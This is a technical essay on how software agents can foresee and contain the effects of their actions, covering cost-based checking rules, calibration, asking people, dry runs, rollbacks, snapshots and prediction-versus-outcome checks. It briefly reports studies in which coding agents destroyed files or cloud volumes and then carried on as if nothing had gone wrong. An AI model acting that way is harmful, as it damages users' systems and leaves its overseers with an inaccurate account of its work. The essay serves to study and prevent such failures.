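Su and colleagues apply the same comparison to every component that depends on a changed interface. The agent can update the component in advance, leave it and risk a breakage, or pay for a check that always shows whether it would break (so q = 1). Let β be the estimated probability that the component breaks, which they take from repeated predictions by their trained model. The rules are:

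update in advance if β > (cost of updating) / (cost of damage)

check first if (cost of checking) + β × (cost of updating) is less than both the cost of updating and β × (cost of damage)

With updating at 1, damage at 5 and a check at 0.2, checking has to beat both other options:

cheaper than leaving it: 0.2 + β < 5β, so β > 0.05

cheaper than updating it: 0.2 + β < 1, so β < 0.8

The agent leaves the component alone below 5%, updates it without checking above 80%, and checks first in between. If it can't check, it switches from leaving to updating at 20%. Checking also helps most at 20%, where it reduces the expected loss from 1 for either other option to 0.4.

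In the car-rental example, where a developer renames the field `customer`, the agent might estimate a 90% chance of breakage for `invoices`, 30% for `calendar` and 2% for `reports`. It would then update `invoices`, check `calendar` and leave `reports` unchanged, but `reports` breaks because it has a hidden dependency on the field. The decision rules are correct for the estimated probabilities, but when a dependency is hidden, the estimate is too low to trigger a check.

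The experiments with these rules had the same weakness. With penalties in the ratio above, checking only the components the rule selected scored 0.764, which was 0.007 more than acting on the predictions without checks and well below checking every dependent. Su and colleagues tried correcting the model's probabilities using outcomes from the training systems. The correction raised the score to 0.775 when each check deducted 0.01 points, but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.738 when each check deducted 0.02.

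The predictions were more useful for deciding when to run a trial of the whole system. Always running the trial scored 0.823. Running it only when the predictions made it look worthwhile scored the same and spent a fifth as much on trials. This makes sense because a whole-system trial also reveals breakages in components that the model didn't name.

When choosing between changes, ranking them correctly matters more than listing every component they would break. Across the models that Su and colleagues compared, pairwise ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 with the excess damage from the chosen change, compared with −0.56 for the F1 score for predicting broken components.

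### Measuring calibration

All of these comparisons need probabilities that mean what they say. An agent is well calibrated if, among all the commands to which it gives a 2% chance of harm, about 2% do harm. To measure this, someone records each probability before the command runs, records the outcome afterwards, and groups the predictions by probability. Suppose 1,000 invented records look like this:

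| Predicted chance of harm | Commands | Harmful | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = 0.9 × |0.03 − 0.01| + 0.1 × |0.20 − 0.30| = 0.028

Although the error is under three percentage points, harm in the larger group is three times as common as predicted, so the agent calculates only a third of the correct expected loss for each of those commands. When losses are rare and large, the groups should be assessed separately.

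The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The score for these records is 0.0436 (lower is better). Predicting the overall rate of 4.7% for every command would give a slightly worse Brier score of 0.0448, but an ECE of zero, the best possible. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that an agent can tell a dangerous command from a harmless one.

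It takes a long record to confirm that harm is rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of deletions do harm after a clean check, someone would need to see about 1,500 such deletions in a row without harm. Few agents will have that many volume deletions on record, let alone with one provider under its current rules.

### How well language models know when they are wrong about code

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) found little agreement between models' confidence and the correctness of the code they wrote, completed or repaired. According to *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), models still do not produce well-calibrated confidence on their own after the later stages of training.

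A common remedy is *Platt scaling*, which converts a raw confidence score s into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B))

A and B come from fitting the curve to past outcomes. *Fine-grained Approaches* reports that a single curve for all outputs works on many programming tasks but is unreliable or untested for revising existing code. It suggests this is because a revision's success often depends on one local edit, which a score for the whole output can obscure. An agent's commands could have a similar problem. A curve fitted to thousands of reads and a handful of deletions may be accurate on average but badly wrong about the deletions.

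These results are about code that models write. *Open the Oyster* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead examines models' confidence when they reason about what code will do. Su and colleagues' model predicted breakages in real libraries with a Brier score of 0.177, which improved to 0.143 after further training on randomly chosen changes. Training on changes chosen because the dependency graph had been wrong about similar ones improved the score only to 0.164, although it made the model best at telling broken components from working ones. A confidence score that only ranks predictions, like Ko and colleagues', is enough to decide which programs to run, but the cost comparison requires the actual probability.

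How reliable a model's stated confidence is also depends on how it is asked. Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek R1-32B on general questions in *Read Your Own Mind* (2025). When the model answered first and then stated its confidence, it was regularly overconfident. Its stated confidence was much more informative when they made it reason at length before answering. They also cite earlier work in which a model could give one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%.

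A more reliable measure in that study was *semantic entropy*, which comes from asking the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

If eight of ten answers are "only staging uses the volume" and two are "production uses it too", the entropy H is about 0.72 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero. Disagreement is a good reason to check, but agreement is weaker evidence because ten answers based on the same incomplete list of services can all be wrong in the same way.

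### Choosing without a reliable probability

An agent often needs only a rough range for p. In the $50,000 example, checking is the cheapest option for any p between about 0.01% and 3.8%, so an agent that can't tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 3% can check without a more precise estimate. If the cheapest option changes within the range, a cautious agent compares the options at the highest p in the range. If p could be as high as 10%, deleting could cost $5,000 on average and checking first $523, so the agent keeps the volume for $200.

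Sometimes the agent can avoid estimating probabilities by using a *conformant plan*, which is planning researchers' term for a plan that works in every state the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent has to stop a job for good, but doesn't know whether the job is queued or running, or whether the queue restarts killed jobs. It can pause the queue, send `kill` and then remove the job from the queue. If the job is queued, `kill` does nothing and the last step removes it. If the job is running, `kill` either ends it or sends it back to the paused queue, where the last step removes it. The plan may still fail in a state the agent didn't consider. Some goals have no conformant plan. For example, if a production service may need a volume, no sequence of commands can delete the volume and also keep it available to the service.

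Another approach is to limit L. A token restricted to staging, or a quota of one deletion an hour, limits the damage even if the agent's estimate of p is badly wrong. The limit has to cover the whole session, because even if a 0.2% chance of harm seems acceptable for one deletion, the chance that at least one of 500 independent deletions causes harm is about 63%.

Irreversible losses deserve extra weight for two reasons. First, using expected cost assumes that gains elsewhere will offset a loss, but a small company that closes after losing $500,000 can't make those gains. Second, an irreversible action can't be undone if later information shows it was a mistake. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this effect in 1974 for decisions about developing natural areas, and it follows from the cost comparison if waiting counts as a check.

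For example, suppose that p is only 0.3%. Deleting the $50,000 volume now has an expected cost of $150, so it seems better than keeping it for $200. But the agent could wait a month for about $17 in rent. If the month includes a billing run that would show up as activity on the volume in 80% of the harmful cases, the expected cost of waiting is:

17 + 0.003 × 0.8 × 200 + 0.003 × 0.2 × 50,000 ≈ $47

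Waiting is cheaper than either deleting now or deciding now to keep the volume for a year.

### Whether caution stops all work

Worst-case reasoning is best kept for losses that are both large and irreversible. Almost any command does damage in some imaginable state, so an agent that applied worst-case reasoning to everything could run almost no commands. For other losses, the agent can compare expected costs, which allows it to act more often. For example, a 2% chance of losing a scratch file worth $10 is an expected loss of 20 cents, so the agent should delete the file.

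Most of an agent's steps also change nothing. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, examined language-model agents on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench and found that only 14% to 18% of steps changed the state, for instance by cancelling a booking. They compared each run with a successful one and counted how far it deviated in the number of state-changing steps and in the number of other steps. A logistic regression then estimated how each extra deviation multiplied the odds of success:

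| Model | Tasks | State-changing step | Other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Shop | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shop | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

If an agent has an 80% chance of success, then at GPT-5's rates on airline tasks, one deviation in a step that changes state lowers that chance to 34%, while one in any other kind of step lowers it only to about 79%.

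Part of this gap arises because τ-bench judges a run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, so an extra cancellation almost always causes a failure, while an extra lookup can't. The regression may also understate the importance of reads. If an agent cancels a booking because it never looked up the fare rules, the regression attributes the failure to the cancellation. The result still supports putting safeguards just before state-changing steps, since that is the last chance to catch an earlier mistake.

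Cuadron and colleagues built such a safeguard. A second model recognises state-changing calls, reminds the agent of the relevant rules and asks the user to confirm a plain-language summary of what is about to happen. This interrupts roughly one turn in six. Together with a method for trimming old context, the safeguard raised Qwen3-Thinking's success by 11% on the shop tasks and 7% on SWE-bench Verified, relative to its earlier scores. Simulated users gave the confirmations in τ-bench, so the test did not measure whether real users would tire of being asked.

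An agent can also be careful without refusing a task. *SABER* (2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, runs coding agents in project workspaces and judges them by their actions and the state they leave behind. It concludes that agents need to recognise unsafe requests and also choose operations that require the fewest privileges and preserve the project's state. For example, an agent can make progress on a clean-up by moving a directory aside instead of deleting it.

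### Asking a person

Some facts are not written down anywhere, such as whether a customer still expects to get old files back. An agent can check these only by asking someone who knows, but agents are bad at knowing when to ask.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve, half of them code changes and half database queries, and put three to five gaps in each. A gap might be a missing value, an ambiguous request or two instructions that contradict each other. For example, one query had to count "quick" pit stops without saying how quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing information only if the question was about one of the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, the share of gaps the agent asked about, and the share of its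 questions that were relevant:

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Queries | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Code | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
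| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Code | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Code | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The success rates understate how well the agents asked questions, because a task counts as solved only if the agent closes every gap. An agent that closed each of four gaps 61% of the time would close all four in 14% of attempts. The share of gaps the agent asked about is a better measure, and it was below 40% for every model on the code tasks. GPT-5.4 usually started work without asking, while Gemini asked broad questions on the database tasks. Newer models may ask better questions.

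Agents found most of the gaps by working on the task. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 only the task description, without database access, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Tests that require agents to ask all their questions before starting work could therefore miss much of the problem. *SWE-Clar* (2026) lets a coding agent inspect the supplied files while it questions a simulated client, but the agent can't start building until the questioning ends. *ClarEval* (2026) offers little to explore because it uses short programming problems, made ambiguous by removing details or constraints or by using vaguer words.

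It seems that models can be trained to ask good questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on Ask-F1, which combines the last two columns of the table. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

Ask-F1 gives needless questions and missed gaps equal weight, which suits tasks where a wrong guess leads to some rework. For the $50,000 volume, a missed gap should count far more than a needless question. If a question takes $30 of someone's time and that person would catch nine in ten harmful deletions, asking is better than deleting outright whenever p is above about 1 in 1,500. The agent could ask hundreds of needless questions for each useful one and still save money on average, provided people keep reading them, because q is close to zero for someone who approves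 every request out of habit.

The information in the question also affects q. Asking only "Run the clean-up?" encourages a yes. A person has specific reasons to object if they are also told that the volume received new data four minutes ago, that its backups are stored on it, and that the agent could not see the production services.

The choice between asking and going ahead again depends on calibration. If a model succeeds alone with probability s, a stronger model or a person succeeds with probability h at an extra cost k, and success is worth V, the model should hand over when:

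s < h − k/V

With h = 0.95, k = 1 and V = 10, the model should hand over the task whenever its own chance of success is below 85%. A model that is 70% likely to succeed but estimates 90% will carry on alone. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* proves a bound on the success of its more elaborate rule that depends on how well calibrated the model's beliefs are, but leaves open whether the signals from current models are good enough.

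### Whether agents use the foresight they have

An agent with a good transition model still has to use it at the right moments and act on its predictions. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes the ideal procedure, in which the agent starts from its beliefs about the current state, simulates several sequences of actions and chooses the one with the best expected progress.

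Agents given a simulator often ignore it or use it badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that handle both text and images, letting them try out actions in simulation before taking them. The results may not carry over to software or to newer models, because the tasks were two grid games, navigation, robot manipulation and questions about pictures, and the models were from 2025 or earlier.

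On the picture questions, five of the nine models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never used it. Use on the other tasks ranged from 7% to 99.6%. Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15% of simulated results. With the simulator available, average success on the games, navigation and manipulation tasks fell by up to 8 percentage points for six models and rose slightly for two. Requiring agents to simulate before every action made results even worse.

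Poor predictions can't explain this, because the simulator was an exact copy of the environment on these tasks. Agents simulated the same thing repeatedly, replanned without moving forward or misread the result. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, though harder tasks may have caused both. GPT-5 did gain in the two games, from 77% to 89% in one and from 6% to 14% in the other. A single wrong move in either can make the goal unreachable, so foresight should help most there, but the gains come from a small number of games.

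Qian and colleagues also noticed that agents tended to simulate one guess to confirm it. They suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing the results. For line 3, the agent would predict what happens if production uses the volume and what happens if it doesn't, then look for a read that distinguishes the two. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) tries to instill this habit through training. A single model proposes actions, predicts the result of each and learns from examples in which such predictions guide the choice of action.

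In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue against predicting a tool's output when the agent can simply run the tool. Several of them had previously worked on SWE-World, which predicts tool output. Before each proposed step runs, their new model classifies it as critical to the task, useful exploration or noise, and rewrites it if it is noise. On 3,000 held-out decisions, the model reached an average F1 of 70.5%, compared with 59.9% for the best general-purpose model. Averaged over six benchmarks, agents scored 3.2 to 6.7 points higher with it than with the strongest alternative method.

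Their argument assumes that the agent can take the real action without serious harm, which is true of a web search or a test run but not of line 3. The labels also measure progress towards the goal, so if an agent is told to clean up a finished project, deleting the volume could be labelled critical even if the production database is on it.

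## Previews, trial runs and comparison with the result

Parts of an action can often run for real without doing harm, and an agent doesn't have to predict those parts. For example, it can let the shell expand the pattern in line 2 and stop before `rm` starts. The table orders seven such rehearsals by how much of the real system they run. (Whether one is worth its cost depends on the comparison of expected losses above.)

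| Rehearsal | What it evaluates | What it leaves out | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing the commands | Variables and file patterns | Everything the commands do | Whatever a `$(...)` or a redirection changes |
| The tool's own preview | The tool's plan, given the state it can read | Whether other systems will accept the plan | Usually only logs and temporary locks |
| Validation on the server | Defaults, permissions and rules for requests | Everything that happens once the server stores the request | Records that add-ons keep |
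| A transaction rolled back | The real change, inside one database | Other systems | Locks and counters |
| A copied file system or container | The whole program | Outside services and other running programs | Anything it can reach over the network |
| A staging copy | Several services together | Production's data and load | Anything staging shares with production |
| A small share of production | The real system with real users | Rare failures, and ones that need full load | Everything within that share |

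### Printed commands and Terraform plans

The easiest way to preview the clean-up script is to put `echo` in front of the commands in lines 2 and 3. If `root` is empty, line 2 then prints a command such as `rm -rf /bin /etc /home`. Line 3 prints its address, so a missing volume identifier is visible. Line 1 has to run unchanged to give `root` a value, which is safe only because `readlink` just reads. If a script has a deletion inside `$(...)`, the shell runs it despite the `echo`. The printed `rm` command also shows only top-level names, so a customer's disk mounted two levels down doesn't appear.

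Many tools have a built-in *preview*, often called a dry run. One of the best known is the plan in Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that changes cloud infrastructure to match a written configuration. HashiCorp's *Plan Modification* describes the plan as giving the expected values and behaviour of the changes. The plan is therefore still a prediction, but it comes from the tool's code instead of the agent's own model.

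Some values in a Terraform plan don't exist until the plan is applied, so Terraform prints `(known after apply)` in their place. Cloud Posse, a company that publishes Terraform modules, describes a new machine that will receive traffic from a load balancer. The plan can show that the load balancer will get a new target, but not the machine's IP address. An agent should mark such values as unknown in its table of effects and read them after the apply.

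Terraform calculates each planned change twice during an apply, according to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Does a framework resource plan modifier run multiple times like a validator?* The first calculation happens before approval, when some inputs may be unknown. The second happens after Terraform has dealt with whatever the change depends on and filled in the missing inputs. A person can therefore approve a plan that contains less information than the one Terraform carries out.

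A plan may also list changes that never happen. According to HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan*, this can occur when the configuration looks up data that depends on a resource about to change. Terraform has to repeat the lookup during the apply, so it marks everything that uses the data as possibly changing. The apply may then change less than the plan listed, or nothing.

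### Plans that pass and deployments that fail

A failure that the preview misses is more serious than a false alarm. *The Terraform Plan Validation Gap That Caused a Production Outage* (John, 2026) describes a change that adds permissions to an access policy. The plan showed an ordinary update with no warnings, but the apply removed the old policy and then failed to create the new one, leaving no policy in place. This is one engineer's account on a personal blog, but the mechanism is general. An agent that sees a replacement in a plan should treat it as a deletion followed by a creation, and work out what would still function if the creation failed.

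Such failures often come from rules that the cloud provider enforces but the tool doesn't check. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes a Terraform program for Microsoft's Azure cloud that compiles but can't be deployed, because it puts a virtual machine and its network card in different regions and gives two of its subnets overlapping address ranges. The researchers' system, Zodiac, collects likely rules from public Terraform projects, then tests each one by deploying a program that follows it and a similar program that breaks it. They found more than 500 rules this way, and over 200 public projects that broke at least one.

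*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports how often templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent of Terraform, fail when deployed. The researchers collected 465 templates that passed a linter, and trial deployments cut the set to 200. Of the syntactically correct templates written by language models, 42.7% failed when deployed. These rates probably overstate the risk for a Terraform plan, because a linter, unlike a plan, doesn't check the cloud account. Some of the collected templates may also have failed only because the researchers had taken them out of their original projects, since missing networks and parameter values were common problems.

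CloudFormation groups all the resources from one template, so a user can delete them together after a failed deployment. Terraform has no built-in rollback, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a failed run can leave some resources in place and others missing. *Automated Bug Discovery in Cloud Infrastructure as Code Updates with LLM Agents* (2025) reports that such tools are rigorously tested for first deployments but show many errors when they add or remove resources later.

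### Dry runs on a Kubernetes server

Kubernetes offers a client-side and a server-side dry run. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the client-side dry run never contacts the server. The client-side dry run therefore misses any mistake that only the server can detect, such as an invalid name in a custom resource (a type of object that users have added to Kubernetes).

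The server-side version sends the real request, marked as a trial run. The server fills in default values, validates the object and passes it through the *admission controllers*, components that can reject or alter a request. It then returns the object it would have stored, without storing it.

A dry run can still have side effects through admission controllers, which may change something themselves. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design proposal for the feature, gives the example of quotas, where handling a request reduces the amount still available. The server therefore processes a dry run only if every admission controller declares that it has no side effects on dry runs. Like the annotations in the Model Context Protocol, this declaration comes from its author and may be wrong.

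Even a faithful server-side dry run stops before most of the effects happen. Kubernetes stores a description of what should exist, and separate programs called controllers then make the system match it. According to the documentation of Knative, which runs applications on Kubernetes, the controllers do nothing during a dry run, no containers start and nothing contacts external systems. A request for a container image that doesn't exist can therefore pass the dry run.

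### Rolling back a schema change

A database transaction can go further, because it makes the real change and then takes it back. In PostgreSQL, this works for most changes to the structure of tables. A developer at the car-rental company could test the renamed field like this:

```
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE bookings RENAME COLUMN customer TO customer_id;
SELECT customer FROM bookings LIMIT 1;
ROLLBACK;
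```

The `SELECT` stands for a query that `reports` makes. It fails because the column `customer` no longer exists, and `ROLLBACK` then restores the old name. The test exposes the hidden dependency if the developer has the query, perhaps from the database's log. It doesn't show that `invoices`, which uses the API, will break.

The rehearsal still affects the live system. `ALTER TABLE` locks the table until the rollback, so every other program that needs `bookings` has to wait. A rollback also doesn't return numbers drawn from a sequence, the counter PostgreSQL uses for new identifiers. A few commands, such as `CREATE DATABASE`, can't run inside a transaction, so they can't be rehearsed this way.

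In MySQL, the same four lines rename the column permanently. According to the MySQL 8.4 manual, statements like `ALTER TABLE` end the open transaction as if the user had entered `COMMIT` first, so `ROLLBACK` cannot undo them. Earlier steps in the transaction become permanent too, so an agent that deletes 10,000 rows as an experiment and then alters a table in the same transaction cannot restore the rows with `ROLLBACK`. MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* advises against putting such statements in a transaction.

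In the manual for MySQL 9.5, "atomic DDL" (DDL is the part of SQL that defines tables) means that a single statement either finishes or changes nothing, even if the server crashes halfway. This guarantee doesn't include being able to reverse the statement with a later command.

### Running the script over a temporary layer

Many commands have neither a preview nor transactions. For these, *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues) presents `try`, a Linux tool that runs any command over a temporary layer on top of the file system. The command reads the real files unless it has already changed them, and anything it writes goes into a separate directory. When it deletes a file, `try` leaves a marker in that directory that hides the real one. The command can therefore read its own changes as it runs, while the real files stay as they were. At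 the end, `try` lists the changes and the user chooses whether to apply them.

One of the researchers' examples is a clean-up script with the same flaw as Steam's. When that script runs under `try`, the user sees a list of changes that includes `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`, and can decline them. The effects of line 2 of the clean-up script would be listed in the same way.

Line 3 would not, because it changes nothing on the local disk. If an agent runs the whole script with `try -n`, which discards the changes at the end, the directory survives but `curl` deletes the real volume. According to its project page, *try* is a prototype that lets all network calls through. Lamprou and colleagues describe an option, `-x`, that blocks the network. With it, `curl` fails, so the trial run doesn't show what line 3 would do. It is better to run only lines 1 and 2 under `try`, with the network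 blocked, and to check the volume with the provider.

To apply the changes afterwards, `try` copies the recorded results onto the real file system instead of running the script again. This avoids a weakness that Kitt (2016) documents in an older tool, `maybe`. That tool intercepts each change to a file, reports success to the program without making the change, and then offers to run the command again for real. The files may have changed by the second run. A program that reads back a file it has just written also gets the old contents, which can change what it does next.

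Lamprou and colleagues compared `try` with the built-in previews of five commands, and the results agreed for three. For one of the other two, `try` listed each renamed file as a deletion and a creation, which is equivalent. The other was `rsync`, a file-copying tool. When the user also asked for a log file, its built-in preview left out effects that `try` recorded. The built-in previews took 0.03 seconds on average, and `try` took 0.26 seconds. On five scripts written by a language model, `try` increased the running time by 10% to 90%.

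A command may also behave differently inside the layer. It appears to run as the administrator, so it can write to files whose permissions would have stopped it outside. It can't send signals to programs outside, so a script that stops a service before deleting its files couldn't stop the service. Containers isolate a command more fully, but they may contain different software. If a container has another version of `readlink`, line 1 could fail in the trial run and succeed on the real machine, or the reverse.

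### Staging and a share of production

A staging copy can show how several services react to a change. In the car-rental example, it would show `invoices` breaking after the rename, and also `reports` if somebody ran `reports` there. An agent should check what a staging copy shares with production before relying on it. At PocketOS, the two shared a storage volume.

The last rehearsal, often called a canary release, sends a small share of real requests to the new version. Rare faults take a long time to appear in it. If a change breaks one request in 1,000, the canary has to handle about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of showing the fault:

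1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Some changes can't be tried on a small scale first. Every service uses the same `bookings` table, so a developer can't rename its `customer` column to `customer_id` for only 1% of customers. Developers usually add `customer_id` as a second column, keep both up to date, and remove `customer` once nothing reads it. Similarly, an agent can't test the deletion of a volume by deleting 1% of it, but it may be able to disconnect the volume for a week. A service that needs the volume will then fail, but only until the agent reconnects it.

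### Snapshots and undo for agents

If an agent can easily restore an earlier state, it can act for real and undo its mistakes. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 save the agent's environment as it works. *Planarian* (2026) takes a snapshot after every tool call. This added 1% to the running time on nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% on 16 build and configuration tasks, compared with 20% and 59% for full snapshots. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports an overhead of 14.5%. When the overhead is under 3%, there is little reason not to take a snapshot before every command.

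The snapshot has to include all the state that matters, including the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that many agent frameworks restore only files and leave that memory unchanged, so after a rollback a program may continue to use settings from a file that no longer exists. Ordinary disk snapshots, which take 10 to 100 milliseconds, have the same limitation. A snapshot of a virtual machine's memory takes 0.2 to 2 seconds.

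Undo also depends on someone noticing the damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

The YoloFS file system shows the agent which files each command changed and holds back all changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, success stayed at 99%, and the agents interrupted the user less often. Eleven tasks is a small sample, but the result on side effects suggests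 that many agents fail to correct mistakes because they never see them.

Recovery works less well in everyday use. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, gathered 128 public reports of people using a recovery feature on real work with an agent. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54, recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in ten. Rollback led to full recovery in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27. In one case, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. Logs led to full recovery in seven of 25 reports, with no outright failures, because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair it.

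These counts are not failure rates, because most of the reports come from GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks and not when undo works.

None of the 38 coding agents and agent platforms in Hapuarachchi's survey could reverse effects that an agent had already caused in outside systems. Some research systems reverse such effects by *compensation*, sending a second request that cancels the first. For instance, if the agent has started a cloud machine, the system sends a request to shut it down. Compensation can't undo line 3, because a new volume from the provider would be empty.

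### Comparing the prediction with the result

Because every rehearsal leaves something out, the agent should treat the real action as a test of its prediction:

1. Write down the predicted changes, the facts that should stay the same, and how to measure both.
2. Act on the smallest scope that could reveal a mistake and still leaves the system working.
3. Measure again and compare.
4. Stop at the first difference without an explanation.
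5. Correct the transition model, or the record of the system's state, before going on.

If P is the set of predicted changes and O the set of observed ones, the comparison has two parts:

missing = P − O

unexpected = O − P

The agent should write P down first because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. A preview can supply part of P if a program can read its output. CLI Agent Spec's *Side Effects & Destructive Operations*, a design guide for command-line tools, recommends that a dry run list what a command would affect and whether the effect is reversible. Its example is an account deletion that would also affect 234 related records. The guide has the agent check this scope before acting. Because agents often overlook damage, a program outside the model should compare P with the result.

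Suppose that the clean-up script's directory is `/srv/old`, and that it contains a folder `cache` with 40 files that take up 2 GB. The agent starts with this folder alone. It predicts that the 40 files will disappear, that the disk will gain 2 GB of free space and that every service will keep running. The deletion gives:

P = {40 files gone, 2 GB freed}

O = {40 files gone}

missing = {2 GB freed}

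On Linux, a deleted file continues to take up space while a program has it open, so something may still be using the supposedly finished project. Hard links to the same files elsewhere on the disk would also keep the space in use. The agent should stop and list the open files. If a program has the deleted files open, the agent can still copy their contents back through the `/proc` directory as long as that program runs. A preview with `try` would have listed the 40 deletions and shown nothing unusual.

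The command in this example also returned an exit code of zero, which by convention means success. It is weak confirmation because it reports only that the program met no error that it counts as one. The clean-up script can return zero in several bad cases:

- `rm -f` returns zero when there was nothing to delete.
- `curl` returns zero when the provider refuses the request, unless the script uses an option such as `--fail`.
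- The script as a whole returns the exit code of its last command, so line 3 can hide a failure in line 1 or 2.

Even a deployment tool can wrongly report success. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes two versions of Terraform in which an apply could report success without making any of the planned changes, and save an empty state file. Terraform then had no record of the infrastructure it was managing. Comparing the state file before and after the apply would have revealed the problem immediately.

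The final state can look right even when an action has happened twice. A customer who receives the same email twice has the same account record as one who receives it once. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, therefore also examines the requests that agents send. It found severe duplicate side effects when an action's confirmation was lost, though its main experiments used two small models.

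The agent's correction depends on the cause of the difference. If a program still had the cache files open, the agent's rule for `rm` omitted that deleted files keep their space while they are open, and its record of the state wrongly listed the project as finished. The agent should correct both and add "no program has files open in the directory" as a precondition for deleting the rest. If the space is missing because another program wrote 2 GB of logs at the same moment, the rule was right, and the agent needs a better measurement.

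## Where predictions break down

An agent can read the source code carefully and still mispredict what an action will do. Most of these errors involve running time and memory, the order of events, installed versions, settings and permissions, or the behaviour of outside services.

### Whether a program stops

The *halting problem* is to decide, given the text of any program P and any input x, whether P eventually stops when it runs on x. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly for every P and x and always stop itself. Suppose that someone had written such a program, H. They could then write this one:

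```
def D(p):
    while H(p, p):
        pass
```

D takes the text of a program and asks H whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D loops forever, and if H answers no, D stops. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops, and if H answers that D loops, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. (Rice's theorem extends this result to other properties of what programs do.)

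Whether P stops on x within a million steps is decidable, because one can run P for a million steps and check. An agent usually needs to know whether a program will stop within a limit like this. The termination test in *CWM* sets no such limit and counts a program as terminating even if it runs for 7.5 million years first, so the result doesn't help an agent that has an hour to finish a deployment.

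An agent can also limit how long a command runs. On Linux, putting `timeout 60` before a command sends it a stop signal after a minute. This makes the running time predictable but the effects less predictable. For example, a deletion that stops halfway leaves an unknown part of the directory behind.

Language models can predict well whether ordinary programs will halt, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software-verification competition, asking whether each program stops on every possible input. With one answer per program, GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 0.98 on the programs that always stop and 0.97 on those that can run forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well.

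The competition's scoring punishes overconfidence. A correct "stops" earns 2 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong "stops" costs 32. If p is the chance that "stops" is right, answering is worthwhile only when:

2p − 32(1 − p) > 0, so p > 32/34 ≈ 0.94

The researchers also drew ten answers from each model and recorded "unknown" whenever the ten disagreed. With this rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 out of a possible 4,079 points, between the two best specialised tools (3,685 and 3,334). A weaker model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 225 points to 2,895, almost entirely because the rule replaced its guesses with "unknown".

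The models were much worse at proving their answers. A model that answered "can run forever" also had to describe the endless loop in a form a program could check. GPT-5 managed this for only 41% of its correct verdicts. Sultan and colleagues used one checker, while the competition accepts a proof if any of several checkers does, so the figure might be somewhat higher under the competition's rules. Still, an agent should treat a model's verdict on termination as a good estimate rather than a guarantee.

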